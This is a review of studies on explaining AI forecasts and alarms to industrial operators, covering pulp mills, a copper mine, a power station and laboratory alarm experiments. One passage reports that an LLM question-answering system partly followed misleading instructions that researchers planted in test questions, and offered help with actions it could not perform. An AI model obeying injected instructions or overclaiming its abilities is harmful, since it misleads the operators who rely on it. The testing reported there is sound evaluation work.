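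When a value looked odd, the operator at Södra Cell checked the trend line to see whether it was really unusual. Most of the alarms that day needed no corrective action, and the operators cleared them. The operator also recalled that the mill had removed an earlier predictive system because its forecasts were inaccurate.

Operators said they would need to know which inputs a forecast used and how likely it was to be right. They disagreed about whether its track record would help. One would take forecasts "with a pinch of salt" without knowing how often past ones had been correct. Another thought such figures would create a false sense of security, because conditions always change. Ljungberg and Kjellberg concluded that a display should count only past forecasts made under conditions like the present ones. This answers the objection but leaves fewer cases to count, and there may be hardly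 any in unusual conditions, when operators most need the figure.

They then built an interactive display with invented data and showed it to four operators from another shift at Braviken. It showed a brightness forecast with a confidence of 42 percent, both as a number and on a gauge, and a blurred band around the forecast line. Most of the four took the 42 percent to be the probability that the forecast would match the outcome. That reading is incomplete because brightness is a continuous quantity, and a forecast almost never matches it exactly. A percentage needs a range, as in "a 42 percent chance that brightness will be within the customer's limits". One operator said that the number meant little without context, and the operators wanted to know whether the forecast lay within the acceptable range and why the system was uncertain.

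One operator correctly described the blurred band as the margin within which the outcome might fall, while another did not understand the colours around the curve. A third found the display easy to read but wanted to keep both the graph and the percentage. All four valued the view of past accuracy, partly because the mill's present systems make it hard to review old decisions. The operator who did not understand the colours also doubted the data, since the mill seldom calibrates its sensors. A confidence figure computed from badly calibrated sensors would not necessarily reflect that problem.

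On an acceptance scale from −2 to +2, the four operators rated the display an average of 0.9 for usefulness and 1.0 for satisfaction, although one rated it negatively throughout. Ljungberg and Kjellberg conclude that communicating uncertainty well leads to more reflective decisions and appropriate reliance. Their evidence is what operators said about a fictitious forecast, and nobody had to make a decision that could turn out right or wrong. The operator who knew least about bleaching said he would have to rely on the system, and he would also have been the least likely to notice a mistake in it.

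### The same symptom in different contexts

In *Data in context*, Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021) reviewed psychology experiments on how people select and combine information, compare situations and infer causes. From these they derived 124 ways software could support an operator, which they illustrated with a machine that packages chocolate bars. The machine's faults depend partly on factors outside it, such as the temperature in the moulding unit, how long the bars waited in a buffer and the quality of the packaging material. The packaging operator usually receives no data on these factors.

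Without such context, the operator can't tell which action to take in response to a symptom. The table lists some of their examples and the action that would follow from each.

| What the operator notices | Further information | What it suggests | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars lie skewed on the belt | Many bars have hollow bottoms | Too little contact with the belt | Slow the machine, which pulls such bars out of line less |
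| Bars lie skewed on the belt | The motor current points to a smeared belt | Too much grip | Clean the belt |
| Temperature is high | The line is making milk chocolate | Bars may melt and soil the belts | Increase the cooling or slow the machine |
| Temperature is high | The line is making dark chocolate | Heat matters less | Perhaps none |
| A belt is soiled | Only the vacuum belt is affected | The edges of its suction holes may be worn | Have someone inspect the belt |

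An operator who saw only that temperature was the highest-scoring input could not tell the milk chocolate day from the dark chocolate day. Müller and colleagues therefore propose messages that state the condition as well as the fact, for example that high temperature is less of a problem now because the operator has reduced the machine speed. They also propose that the software warn of side effects, such as bars overflowing the buffer when the machine runs too slowly, which may force the moulding unit to stop.

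Past cases need the same treatment, because people tend to judge similarity by surface features. In one example, an old case has the same speed and temperature as today, but the line was making dark chocolate, so settings that worked then may cause trouble now. In another, the moulding temperature was lower, but the bars had stayed in the buffer longer and warmed up there, so the case is still comparable. A search that measured only the distance between sensor readings could easily rank the first case as more similar than the second, which would be wrong. Müller and colleagues suggest that the software explain why a case matches and also show a case with the same symptom but a different cause, as a doctor considers alternative diagnoses.

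Operators can also mislead themselves through what they choose to inspect. If they check for hollow bottoms only after a stoppage and find them in, for example, 25 percent of cases, they may well blame the hollow bottoms. But in this example, 18 percent of situations without a fault had them too, so finding them is weak evidence about the cause. Delays also make causes harder to identify, because a change in the moulding unit affects the bars at the packaging machine only after about an hour, and the delay varies with the time spent in the buffer.

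These messages are illustrations, and Müller and colleagues did not test whether they help operators act better. They would also take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to describe formally how the machines, the product and the faults are connected, and experts find it hard to put such knowledge into words. Some of the relevant quantities have no sensor, including the temperature of the chocolate filling. Müller and colleagues therefore want the software to show what it cannot take into account. They also warn that operators may too readily trust a picture that looks neat and complete, and miss its mistakes.

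### Needs that recur, and where they conflict

The Swedish operators and the chocolate examples both suggest that operators need information about what they can change. Pereira and colleagues complain that data scientists can interpret feature scores but factory operators can rarely act on them. Their example is a system that shows a worker's fatigue score and identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, but gives no instructions. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), who worked with the German plastics company REHAU, give an example from process control in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*. Eight adjustable settings control the pressure in REHAU's extruders, the machines that melt plastic and press it into shape. The machines also report many temperatures and other readings. If a ranking mixes the settings with the readings,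 the operator has to work out which ones can be adjusted.

REHAU already has a tool that lets operators quickly draw on past experience. An operator with a quality defect clicks through a tree from the broad area to the specific fault and sees the usual remedies, with an estimate of how often each has worked. The operator then reports whether the suggestion helped, and a good report promotes it for the next person. Operators get a remedy before they have to give feedback, as the pulp operators asked. But an overall success rate has the same weakness that the Braviken operator saw in past accuracy. A remedy that usually works for one material may fail for another, and an overall rate would not show this unless the tool tracked the materials separately.

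Heider and colleagues also asked how long an explanation should be. After a pilot interview with the director of REHAU's smart-factory department, they interviewed four employees for about 45 minutes each. For operators, the interviewees recommended two or three sentences of text, shown only on request and without formulae. Two of the four added that graphs and dashboards would not help. A process engineer and a member of the data department wanted any recommendation to highlight at most three or four settings, and both suggested including pictures of the defects that poor settings can cause.

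Pulp operators, by contrast, asked for more graphs. The difference may come from the work, since control-room operators read trends all day, while extruder operators stand at a machine. But the four people at REHAU were also speaking for others. Two had started as operators and now had management duties, and two worked in the data department, so their answers may partly reflect a manager's idea of what operators can cope with.

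A short message also has a drawback, because it hides the evidence from the operator. Müller and colleagues propose that the software combine the evidence itself when time is short. Given milk chocolate, a warm moulding unit, a long wait in the buffer and high motor currents, it would tell the operator only that the conveyor belt may need cleaning. The operator can act on that at once, but cannot see whether one of the four readings is wrong. Offering the evidence on request helps only if the operator has time to ask for it. An operator with a four-hour Kappa forecast has time, but one with trays falling off a conveyor probably does not.

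Feedback raises a similar conflict between speed and safety. *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (Schroth, Hake and colleagues, 2022) describes a concept for an assistance system at a German mill that makes paper from waste paper. Each of the system's "knowledge cards" links a malfunction to its cause and possible remedies. Operators can confirm, reject or correct a suggestion, but an editor has to approve every change to a card, because acting on wrong knowledge can be costly. This review protects the next shift from one person's mistaken theory, but it also delays the visible response that, according to the pulp operators, keeps people contributing.

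### What interviews cannot settle

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. The samples are small, and apart from the REHAU study and the two German concepts, which involved no interviews, they come from Swedish pulp and paper mills. The studies are also not independent. Researchers from the engineering company ABB worked on both the ten-operator study and the design workshops, and Ljungberg and Kjellberg wrote their thesis at ABB, building on the EXPLAIN project. Hashmati and colleagues acknowledge that their sketches may have influenced the workshop participants' choices, and they recommend starting with a session in which operators produce the ideas.

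Larger interview studies often leave operators out. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023) reports interviews with 36 people, most of them concerned with machine learning in industrial automation and autonomous vehicles. Nineteen were data scientists, one was a domain expert, and none was listed as a machine operator.

Interviews and observation would have a more basic limitation even with a large and varied sample. Müller and colleagues argue that people cannot give valid reports of their own thinking and often cannot imagine help they have never had. Observation shows only how people work today. Watching the ten operators search old trends cannot show whether they do so because it is the best way to find a remedy or because trend charts are the only tool their control system gives them.

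Relying on operators' requests can also remove something useful. Ljungberg and Kjellberg began with a guideline that displays should present both good and bad outcomes, because psychologists have found that people judge the same risk differently depending on how it is worded. They dropped it because no operator had asked for it and because most participants in a workshop with ten designers, researchers and students at ABB could not turn it into a sketch. Neither reason shows whether the guideline would have improved decisions. An interview can likewise record both sides of the disagreement over past accuracy, but only a test with right and wrong forecasts could show which operator was correct. Laboratory experiments on likelihood information do score decisions this way.

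In one of the clearest requests, operators at Braviken wanted to see whether the software considered the same variables as they did, and would trust it more if so. This is a sensible check on a bad model, but an operator who accepts a forecast only when it agrees with their own reasoning will get little help when that reasoning is wrong. Müller and colleagues cite evidence in their review that people look for information that supports what they already think. They suggest that the software present evidence against the operator's current explanation, for example by pointing out that the motor current contradicts the hollow-bottom theory. Among the interviewed operators, the one who wanted the software to answer with a question came closest to asking for this.

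## Trials of explanation displays with working operators

In a trial, researchers can watch how operators interpret an explanation on a screen, whereas in an interview operators have to imagine how one would help. The EXPLAIN project ran three such trials, with operators from a copper mine, the pulp industry and a power station. A fourth trial tested explanations written by a language model, but AI professionals rated them rather than operators.

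### Forecasts for copper flotation and pulp cooking

Flotation separates copper minerals from finely ground rock, using chemicals that make the mineral particles stick to air bubbles and rise to the surface. For their 2024 trial, Zhang and colleagues trained one neural network on a mine's records to forecast the result of flotation and another on a pulp mill's records to forecast Kappa. Both networks weight their inputs as they forecast, so they provide feature importance without a separate program.

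The dashboard had four views. One plotted the forecast, and another used intervals to show how precise past forecasts had been. A third was a matrix of each sensor's importance. The last plotted any sensor the operator selected and marked the moments the model had weighted most heavily.

*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes sessions with eight mine operators and six mill operators. Each operator sat with two facilitators in a separate room, because testing in the control room might have interfered with production. The facilitators revealed the views one at a time and asked the operator to say aloud what each one showed. They did not explain the views beforehand, and Brorsson and colleagues think an explanation could have hidden the operators' misunderstandings.

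Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance, but it was still somewhat useful because it led them to open the high-scoring sensors first. The markings on individual sensor trends added little, since the matrix had already shown operators which sensors influenced the model's predictions.

The more serious problem was that operators with little knowledge of AI commonly took a high score to mean that the variable would raise or lower Kappa or copper recovery. The mistake is natural, because a list of "important" sensors looks like the result of the search for causes that operators make when Kappa drifts.

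Even when a high-scoring variable is a real cause, its score is a poor guide to action. The weights in this type of network have no sign, so operators cannot tell from a high score for cooking temperature whether to raise or lower it. Operators also cannot adjust some inputs. The flotation model used the day of the month, and operators did not understand why it was there. The date might improve predictions if, for example, maintenance followed a monthly schedule, but it does not itself affect the ore.

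Operators also struggled to work out why a sensor had received its score, even after looking through its readings. Some understood the matrix but disagreed with which sensors the model prioritized. This may be the most useful reaction, since an operator who thinks a forecast rests on the wrong sensors has a reason to doubt it, though the operator may be wrong.

Some operators at both sites made a different mistake with the precision intervals, taking them for the limits within which the process should stay. For example, if the model forecast a Kappa of 34 and half of its past forecasts were within 1 unit of the real value, the display would show an inner band from 33 to 35. An operator who read this band as the acceptable range would see the forecast in the middle and do nothing, although 34 is well above the real limit of 32. The facilitators corrected the mistake when it came up, but even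 then operators generally did not use the intervals to judge the forecast.

Most participants also thought that the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the result. A few believed that it acted directly on the process, by dosing reagents at the mine or by changing the H-factor (a figure that combines cooking time and temperature) at the mill. The mistake is understandable, because control rooms already have software that calculates and applies the best dose of a liquid. Zhang and colleagues worry that operators who believe this may hesitate to correct the model in case a careless comment disturbs the plant.

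A few operators said they would trust the model less if its forecasts turned out wrong. According to the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, operators, unlike designers, often do not distinguish a model from its explanation. A wrong forecast could therefore make them distrust a correct explanation of how the model produced it, just when that explanation could help them find out what went wrong.

### Guessing a hidden forecast

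The same sessions included a test of forward simulatability. A facilitator covered a new forecast with paper and left the explanations visible. The operator then pointed to where the hidden line should run and said by how many units the value would rise or fall.

Brorsson and colleagues report that two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators based their guesses on the explanations. However, they describe a sample of six pulp operators and eight flotation operators, and do not account for the difference. On either set of numbers, under a third of all the operators used the explanations. These four had also shown a better grasp of the explanations while thinking aloud. The others looked at the sensors they check every day and predicted the process itself.

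Covering the forecast made sense because it puts operators in the position they are in on a normal shift. But it undermines the test, because an operator who predicts the process will usually match the model's forecast too. If Kappa is about to rise to 34 and the model forecasts this correctly, an operator who ignores the explanations can also guess 34, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the operator understands the model.

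The two approaches give different answers only when the model is wrong. Suppose a faulty thermometer leads the model to forecast 34 although Kappa will stay at 30. An operator who follows the model's reasoning would guess 34, and one who goes by experience would guess 30. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers balance the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones. An operator who can give both numbers would be best for the control room, because they know what the model will forecast and why not to follow it. A test that asks only for the hidden forecast would not identify such an operator.

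The test did reveal a fault in the display, which lacked sensors that the operators normally use. All eight flotation operators had trouble finding the information they needed, but the researchers learned why only after several follow-up questions. A researcher who had only the guesses might have blamed the operators or the explanations.

The designers later rebuilt the flotation dashboard with an uncertainty band around the forecast, similar past cases, a plot of current sensor trends and a list of alternative models. The EXPLAIN Project reports operators' reactions without counts. Operators differed in how well they understood the uncertainty band, so replacing the intervals had not removed the difficulty. They liked being able to explore different models but found the sensor plots more useful. Past cases helped when they showed a strategy that had worked, but the display drew the old trends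 over the current ones, which could be confusing.

Some users also believed that a machine-learning system could outperform them because it took in more data. An operator who believes this might defer to a forecast over their own judgment, even when they are watching a sensor whose data the model does not receive.

### Past cases beside importance scores

In February 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested their counterfactual prototype with five operators at a pulp and paper manufacturer. The screen showed five past cases, a panel for comparing their sensor readings with the current ones, and a bar chart of feature importance. The chart gave each sensor's score for the current forecast and for whichever past case the operator selected.

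The sessions had three parts. First, operators received an introduction to both kinds of explanation, explored the prototype for a few minutes and answered five factual questions with the facilitator's help, such as when the target value was at its lowest. They then investigated the forecast on the screen, suggested causes and said what they would do to prevent a similar problem. Finally, they filled in a survey.

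On a seven-point scale, all five operators rated their understanding of feature importance in the context of the questions at 6, and four gave the counterfactual examples the same rating. In the survey, four of the five said the combination of the two had improved their understanding of why the model made its predictions. For finding an adjustment, three said counterfactual examples alone had helped and one said both had.

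This pattern fits the distinction between explaining the model and explaining the process. It also fits the operators' habit of searching old trends. Nearly all the operators used the comparison panel extensively.

The votes are limited evidence for the combination, because a vote for it did not always mean that an operator had used both parts. In the interviews, some operators relied mainly on the historical comparisons. The factual questions tested whether operators could read the charts, so an operator could answer them all correctly and still believe that a high score indicates a cause.

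The prototype also had a serious defect. Some sensor names were wrong, both in the model and on the screen, because the developers had matched identification codes to the wrong descriptions. They discovered this too late to correct it before the sessions, so they told the operators and asked them to treat the prototype as an interactive mock-up. They acknowledge that some operators may have struggled with the problem-solving questions because of the errors.

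Wrong names matter most for the question about adjustments. If a past case differs from today in a curve that is labelled as the chip feed rate but shows a temperature, the operator would either propose changing the wrong thing or notice that the curve behaves oddly and stop trusting the comparison. The three operators who chose counterfactual examples were therefore endorsing the idea of looking at past cases more than any adjustment they had found with this prototype. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the operators' proposed actions would have worked.

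Some operators were dissatisfied when a past case did not closely match the current readings. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable because the search returns only cases in which Kappa stayed in range. A past case with exactly the current readings that still ended well would have to differ in something no sensor recorded. The operators seem to have sensed this, because they asked when the case happened, whether a value came from a process sensor or the laboratory, and what outside factors had affected the process.

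### Locating faults at the Boxberg power station

Dix and colleagues built a dashboard for the Boxberg power station to deal with faults that have already begun to show. Four or five operators run the unit from its control room. They described a good shift as one on which little happens, but the work increases sharply when something goes wrong, from causes such as the varying quality of coal from nearby mines or starting up and shutting down the plant. Control-room operators watch the alarms and trends, and field operators inspect and repair the equipment.

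In September 2023 the researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators during a regular training day at the company's simulator centre. They then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. The five included control-room and field operators, from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked at the company for 40 years. Each rated the parts of the dashboard from 0, "not helpful at all", to 4, "absolutely helpful".

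All five operators gave the ring chart of sensor contributions the highest rating, and they said it would help them decide where to send the field operator. Most also rated the comparison of actual and normal trends as absolutely helpful. Their current system does not show a sensor's normal values beside its readings, so they must look up the configured limits elsewhere and compare by hand.

The operators rated the list of alarms highly because it saved them from searching for the alarms that belong to a particular disturbance. The researchers had doubted that the list would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm. The operators thought similar past anomalies would be most useful where somebody had already investigated the cause. Field operators keep a log book of repairs, so a past anomaly could lead directly to a remedy that had worked.

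Some requests concerned inexperienced staff. The chart labelled sensors with the standard codes for power-station equipment, which experienced control-room operators can read but young field operators often cannot. After the interviews, the researchers added a function that decodes the labels and a short text that summarises the anomaly. The text is filled in from a template, which calls a score "very high", for example, if it exceeds a set threshold. Both additions came too late for the operators to rate them.

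The operators agreed that the software should only alert them and never intervene by itself. They worried most about the buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly, because a colleague who habitually rejected everything could train the software to hide real faults from the whole crew. They liked being able to write comments, which reminded them of their shift books, but expected different people to leave conflicting explanations of the same anomaly.

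### Why sensor scores helped at the power station

Feature importance confused most of the operators at the mine and the pulp mill, but it was the favourite at the power station. The table compares how operators in the three trials responded to it.

| | Mine and pulp mill | Pulp mill with past cases | Power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scores measured | The weight the model gave each sensor in a forecast | The same, with scores for a past case alongside | Each sensor's share of the total deviation from normal |
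| How operators got to know the display | They described it aloud without a prior explanation | An introduction and a few minutes of exploration | A presentation to the group |
| What they did with it | Interpreted it and guessed a hidden forecast | Investigated a forecast and suggested actions | Rated how helpful it would be |
| Result for the scores | Most did not understand them at first, and some read them as causes | All five rated their understanding 6 out of 7 | All five gave them the highest rating |

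The most likely reason is that the operators had different tasks. A power-station operator uses the ring chart to find out where in the plant to look, so the highest-scoring sensor doesn't have to be the cause. If a roller mill clogs, the sensors around it will read abnormally, and any of them can direct the field operator to the right machine. The field operator then finds the cause by looking and listening. One mentioned that a strange engine noise can be heard on the spot but not from the control room.

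A digester operator who sees a Kappa forecast of 34 has to choose a setting, since there may be no fault to send anyone to find. To choose it, the operator needs to know whether a variable affects Kappa, in which direction and by how much, and the scores don't show any of this.

The ring chart's shares are also easier for an operator to check than the model's weights. When a share is large, the operator can open the sensor's trend and see how far the sensor is from normal. Operators at the mine and the mill could not work out where the model's weights came from, even with the sensor trends in front of them.

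This qualifies Pereira and colleagues' complaint that operators can rarely act on feature scores. Even at the mine and the mill, operators used the matrix to choose which sensors to open first. Scores seem to help operators decide what to check, but they fail when operators take them as the answer.

But the trials also differed in method, which could explain part of the contrast. The power-station operators had heard the designers present the chart before they rated it, and nobody asked them to explain in their own words what a share meant. A think-aloud session might have shown that some of them also read the largest share as the cause. The mistake would have been less serious at the power station, but a field operator could still start by repairing a valve that was only reacting to a fault elsewhere.

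The ratings also did not depend on whether the chart was right. In the tests by Fung and colleagues, the signal with the largest error was usually not the one where the anomaly had started. If the Boxberg chart were no better, the sensor it ranked first would often be the wrong one, though it might still be in the right part of the plant. The operators could not have discovered this, because the dashboard ran on exported data and they did not use it to locate a fault.

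### Language-model explanations rated on behalf of workers

A plain-language summary might prevent some of these misreadings. Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, built a system that answers questions in ordinary sentences. They used it with a robot that places screws into holes at various angles and a model that predicts whether the placement will succeed.

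The system stores its facts in a knowledge graph, a network in which each entry links to related ones. For example, an entry for the screw-placing task links to the models that predict its success and to the data used to train them. When a user asks a question, a language model (a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o) picks the relevant type of entry and the specific entries to start from. It then requests linked entries step by step until it has enough to answer or finds nothing new. This is meant to base the answer on stored facts instead of what the language model learned in training.

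Twenty people with professional experience in AI each rated eight answers meant for a developer and eight meant for a worker, from 1 to 5, on helpfulness and understandability, structure, and length. Ratings were in the middle to upper part of the scale for both roles. The answers for developers scored slightly higher, and the raters agreed more about them. Ratings for the length of the answers for workers fell as the questions became more complex. Raters found unexplained technical terms confusing and preferred a short summary followed by optional detail.

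Bayer and colleagues write of feedback from "worker participants", but the same AI professionals gave the ratings in both roles, so the difference between the roles shows what AI professionals think a worker would want. They may well be right about the length, since the employees interviewed at REHAU also recommended a few sentences for operators. But they are poorly placed to notice what the mine and mill trial revealed, because they already know that a high score is not a cause and that a forecasting model does not move valves.

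The researchers also checked that all the rated answers were factually correct, so that the ratings would concern only presentation. This is a reasonable way to compare writing styles, but it excludes incorrect answers, where clear writing could do harm.

A separate set of 24 difficult questions shows how such cases might arise. When asked whether picking up or placing screws was easier, the system chose picking without asking what "easier" meant. One of its reasons was that the graph linked no predictive models to picking, which it took as a sign of simplicity, but it may be that nobody had built such a model yet. The system handled most questions with a false premise well, but it often offered help with actions it could not perform, and it sometimes partly followed instructions that the researchers had planted in a question to mislead it. An operator would have trouble spotting these errors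 because the wrong answers are as fluent as the right ones.

### High ratings and wrong decisions

Asking operators to think aloud is a good way to find misreadings. A questionnaire would not have predicted that an operator might mistake the spread of past errors for the limits of the process, and sessions with eight operators were enough to show that the flotation display lacked essential sensors. Such sessions also show whether a display fits the way operators work. At the mine and the mill, operators had to find a sensor, memorise its value and scroll to the next one, whereas in their own system they plot several variables on one chart.

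Ratings are less informative. They can show which part of a display operators want, and the power-station operators gave good reasons for their choices. But people can rate an explanation as helpful when it has misled them. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an online study that measured how often this happens. Thirty-two participants looked at inspection images with a verdict and an explanation from one of three AI systems, then said whether they thought the verdict was correct and whether the explanation had helped. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could count the explanations that participants found helpful but that led them to the wrong judgment.

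Misleading explanations made up 3.1 percent of the responses for one system, 11.7 percent for another and 18.4 percent for the third. If each system received a third of the 582 responses, that is about 6, 23 and 36 responses. One system was rated slightly more helpful but was much more likely to mislead people, so a comparison of ratings alone would have favoured it. The participants were not working inspectors, who might have caught more of the errors.

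*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations written by language models in five tasks and found that well-written explanations are not always useful. A coherent explanation can reassure the reader while the underlying model is failing. The judges were also language models, so the result gives reason to expect the same of people but doesn't show it. The researchers think the gap between quality and usefulness could be larger for human readers, who tend to be more easily impressed by fluent text.

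There is a hint of this among operators too. In the bleaching display that Ljungberg and Kjellberg showed at Braviken, operators could change an input and see how the forecast changed. They said this increased their trust in the predictions, but the forecast was fictitious, so they could not have judged from the screen whether it deserved that trust. The four operators' answers to the additional questions about comprehensibility and trustworthiness averaged 0.67 on the scale from −2 to +2, with wide differences between operators.

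None of the three trials with operators compared decisions made with and without an explanation. None deliberately included wrong forecasts or false anomalies and counted how many the operators rejected. The trials therefore cannot show whether the explanations improved decisions, or whether operators relied on the software more when it was right than when it was wrong. The use of separate rooms and mock-ups made these effects harder to assess, because accepting a bad forecast there doesn't affect the pulp.

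Researchers could test some of this without interfering with a running plant. At Boxberg, for example, the field operators' log book records what they found and repaired. Researchers could select past anomalies with a known cause, show them to operators with and without the ring chart, and ask where each operator would send a colleague. They could include some anomalies for which the chart points to the wrong machine. Operators who send the colleague there anyway have over-relied on the chart, regardless of how they rate it.

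## Laboratory experiments on showing how likely a fault is

Unlike the researchers who ran the trials with working operators, laboratory experimenters choose which alarms are real, so they can count correct decisions. Psychologists have used this control mainly to study likelihood information, particularly alarms with more than one level. A likelihood alarm indicates how probable a fault is, for example with a red light for a probable fault and an amber one for a possible fault, whereas a plain alarm is only on or off.

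### When an alarm is worth acting on

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often faults occur, what proportion of them the alarm detects, and how often it goes off when nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule combines the three:

share real = (fault rate × detection rate) / [fault rate × detection rate + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose software checks a pump for blockages at regular intervals, and the pump is blocked in 5 percent of the intervals. The alarm detects 90 percent of the blockages and also goes off in 10 percent of the intervals without one. In 1,000 intervals, there are 45 real alarms from the 50 intervals with a blockage and 95 false alarms from the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 percent, are real. An operator who knew only that the alarm detects 90 percent of blockages would probably expect a much higher figure.

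An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on. Suppose cleaning the pump costs 200, whether or not it is blocked, and cleaning a blocked pump avoids a loss of 1,000. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, cleaning avoids an average loss of 1,000 × p. The operator should clean the pump when p exceeds the cost of cleaning divided by the loss avoided, which is 20 percent here. If p is 32 percent, it pays to clean the pump after every alarm, although about two thirds of the cleanings are unnecessary.

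Most alarms go off when a score passes a threshold. Adding a second, higher threshold to the same score splits the alarms into two levels without any new sensor.

| Alarm | Blockages detected | False-alarm rate | Real alarms in 1,000 intervals | False alarms in 1,000 intervals | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| High level | 60% | 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 76% |
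| Low level | 30% | 9% | 15 | 85.5 | 15% |

The probability of a blockage exceeds the 20 percent threshold only for high-level alarms. Acting on all 140 alarms costs 33,000, which is 28,000 for the cleanings and 5,000 for the five undetected blockages. Acting only on high-level alarms costs 27,900, which is 7,900 for the cleanings and 20,000 for the 20 untreated blockages. Adding the second level saves 5,100 but quadruples the number of untreated blockages. If a blockage cost 2,000, the threshold would drop to 10 percent, both levels would justify cleaning, and the split would save nothing. Likelihood information can improve a decision only if the best action differs between levels.

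The operator can often check an alarm before acting, by looking at a trend or sending a colleague to the pump. Suppose a check always shows whether the pump is blocked. Checking is then cheaper than cleaning at once if it costs less than (1 − p) × 200, the average waste on needless cleaning, and cheaper than ignoring the alarm if it costs less than p × 800, the average net loss from leaving blockages alone. The first limit is 48 for the high level, and the second is 119 for the low level. If each check costs 100, the operator should clean the pump after a high-level alarm and check after a low-level one, for a total of 25,950. With the plain alarm, the best policy is to check every time, which costs 28,000. With checks available, the second level therefore saves only 2,050. If checks cost less than 48, the operator would check every alarm under either design, and the second level would save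 nothing.

### Obeying, ignoring and checking alarms

People do not necessarily follow such rules. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 students operated a simplified chemical plant on a computer. The students ordered chemicals, which required subtracting one number from another, while responding to an alarm that checked the quality of filled containers. About six containers arrived each minute, and the students had five seconds to click a rework button or let each one pass.

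In every group, the alarm detected 80 percent of the bad containers and went off for 40 percent of the good ones. Only the share of bad containers differed between groups, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were real. By Bayes' rule, about 5 percent of the containers were bad in the first group and about 82 percent in the last. The right response to the same alarm can therefore differ greatly between two plants, or in one plant before and after an overhaul.

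Each student first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's true record. A correct response earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so reworking a container was the better choice only when the chance of a fault was above 50 percent.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. When 70 or 90 percent of alarms were real, 16 of 21 students acted on nearly all of them, which was the best policy. Of the other 35 students, whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, three acted on nearly all, and 16 acted on some and ignored others.

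This mixture is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a real alarm from a false one. In the 30 percent group, the students who mixed their responses acted on 47 percent of the alarms on average. Responding to a random 47 percent of alarms gives the correct decision about 51 percent of the time, while ignoring every alarm gives it 70 percent of the time. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to disregard alarms altogether.

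Ignoring alarms after many false ones is known as the cry-wolf effect. Doing so was often rational under the experiment's rules, but in a plant a missed fault can be far worse than a needless intervention. Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm when missed faults are dangerous and operators cannot check whether an alarm is true. They describe this rule as the usual procedure in chemical control rooms.

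In the second experiment, 80 other students could check a container before deciding. A check was always accurate but took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90 percent real alarms. Even when nine out of ten alarms were false, no student ignored nearly all of them.

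Students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions because they checked more of them. They responded correctly to 98 percent of alarms when 10 percent were real, but to only 82 percent when 70 percent were real. Checking took time from the other task. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were real, students placed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

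The students also responded differently to equal risks. When 90 percent of alarms were real, many accepted a 10 percent risk of a needless rework and acted without checking. But when 10 percent were real, they would not accept a 10 percent risk of passing a bad container, although they lost two points for either mistake. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it. The cover story about a chemical plant may also have made missed faults seem worse.

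In the third experiment, making each check take about 14 seconds hardly changed this pattern. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment had a larger effect. Students acted directly on most alarms when 70 percent were real, and three of the 12 students in the 10 percent group ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Checking remained the most common response when 30 or 50 percent of alarms were real. These results suggest that operators would stop checking in an alarm flood, when they have many other things to do, even if each check were easy.

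Students also checked fewer containers after a green light when they had an extra task. In the second experiment, students without the extra task hardly ever checked when 2 percent of containers with a green light were bad, but they checked about 40 percent of them when 7 percent were bad. With the extra task, students checked only about 9 percent in the 7 percent condition.

### Alarms with several levels

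Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested likelihood alarms with 60 participants in the same simulated plant. The alarm went off for 68 of every 100 containers, and 29 of those 68 were bad. Half the participants saw the same red alarm each time. The others saw 16 red alarms, of which 88 percent were real, and 52 amber warnings, of which 29 percent were real. Wrong decisions again carried equal penalties, so acting on an alarm was worthwhile only if it was more than 50 percent likely to be real. Without checks, the best policy for the plain alarm was to ignore it, which meant 29 errors, while participants with two alarm levels could act on every red alarm and ignore every amber warning, which meant 17.

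Participants who could not check came fairly close to this. They acted on 99 percent of the red alarms and 31 percent of the amber warnings, while those with the plain alarm acted on about 70 percent of its signals. The likelihood alarm led to fewer wrong decisions than the plain alarm. The cry-wolf effect remained, but it mostly affected the warnings, which were usually right to ignore.

When participants could check, the likelihood alarm no longer led to fewer wrong decisions, because both groups checked most signals that could be false. Those with the plain alarm checked 92 percent of its signals. Those with the likelihood alarm also checked 92 percent of the amber warnings, but only 37 percent of the red alarms. They acted on the other red alarms at once, and so placed more correct orders. As in the pump example, a second alarm level helps less when people can check, and the remaining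 benefit is mostly saved time.

Participants also trusted the likelihood alarm more, although both systems gave the same number of alerts and had the same first threshold. Wiczorek and Manzey expected this, because a wrong "possibly" alert looks less like a system error than a wrong "too high" alert. But when checks were available, trust in the likelihood alarm fell over the session while trust in the plain alarm rose.

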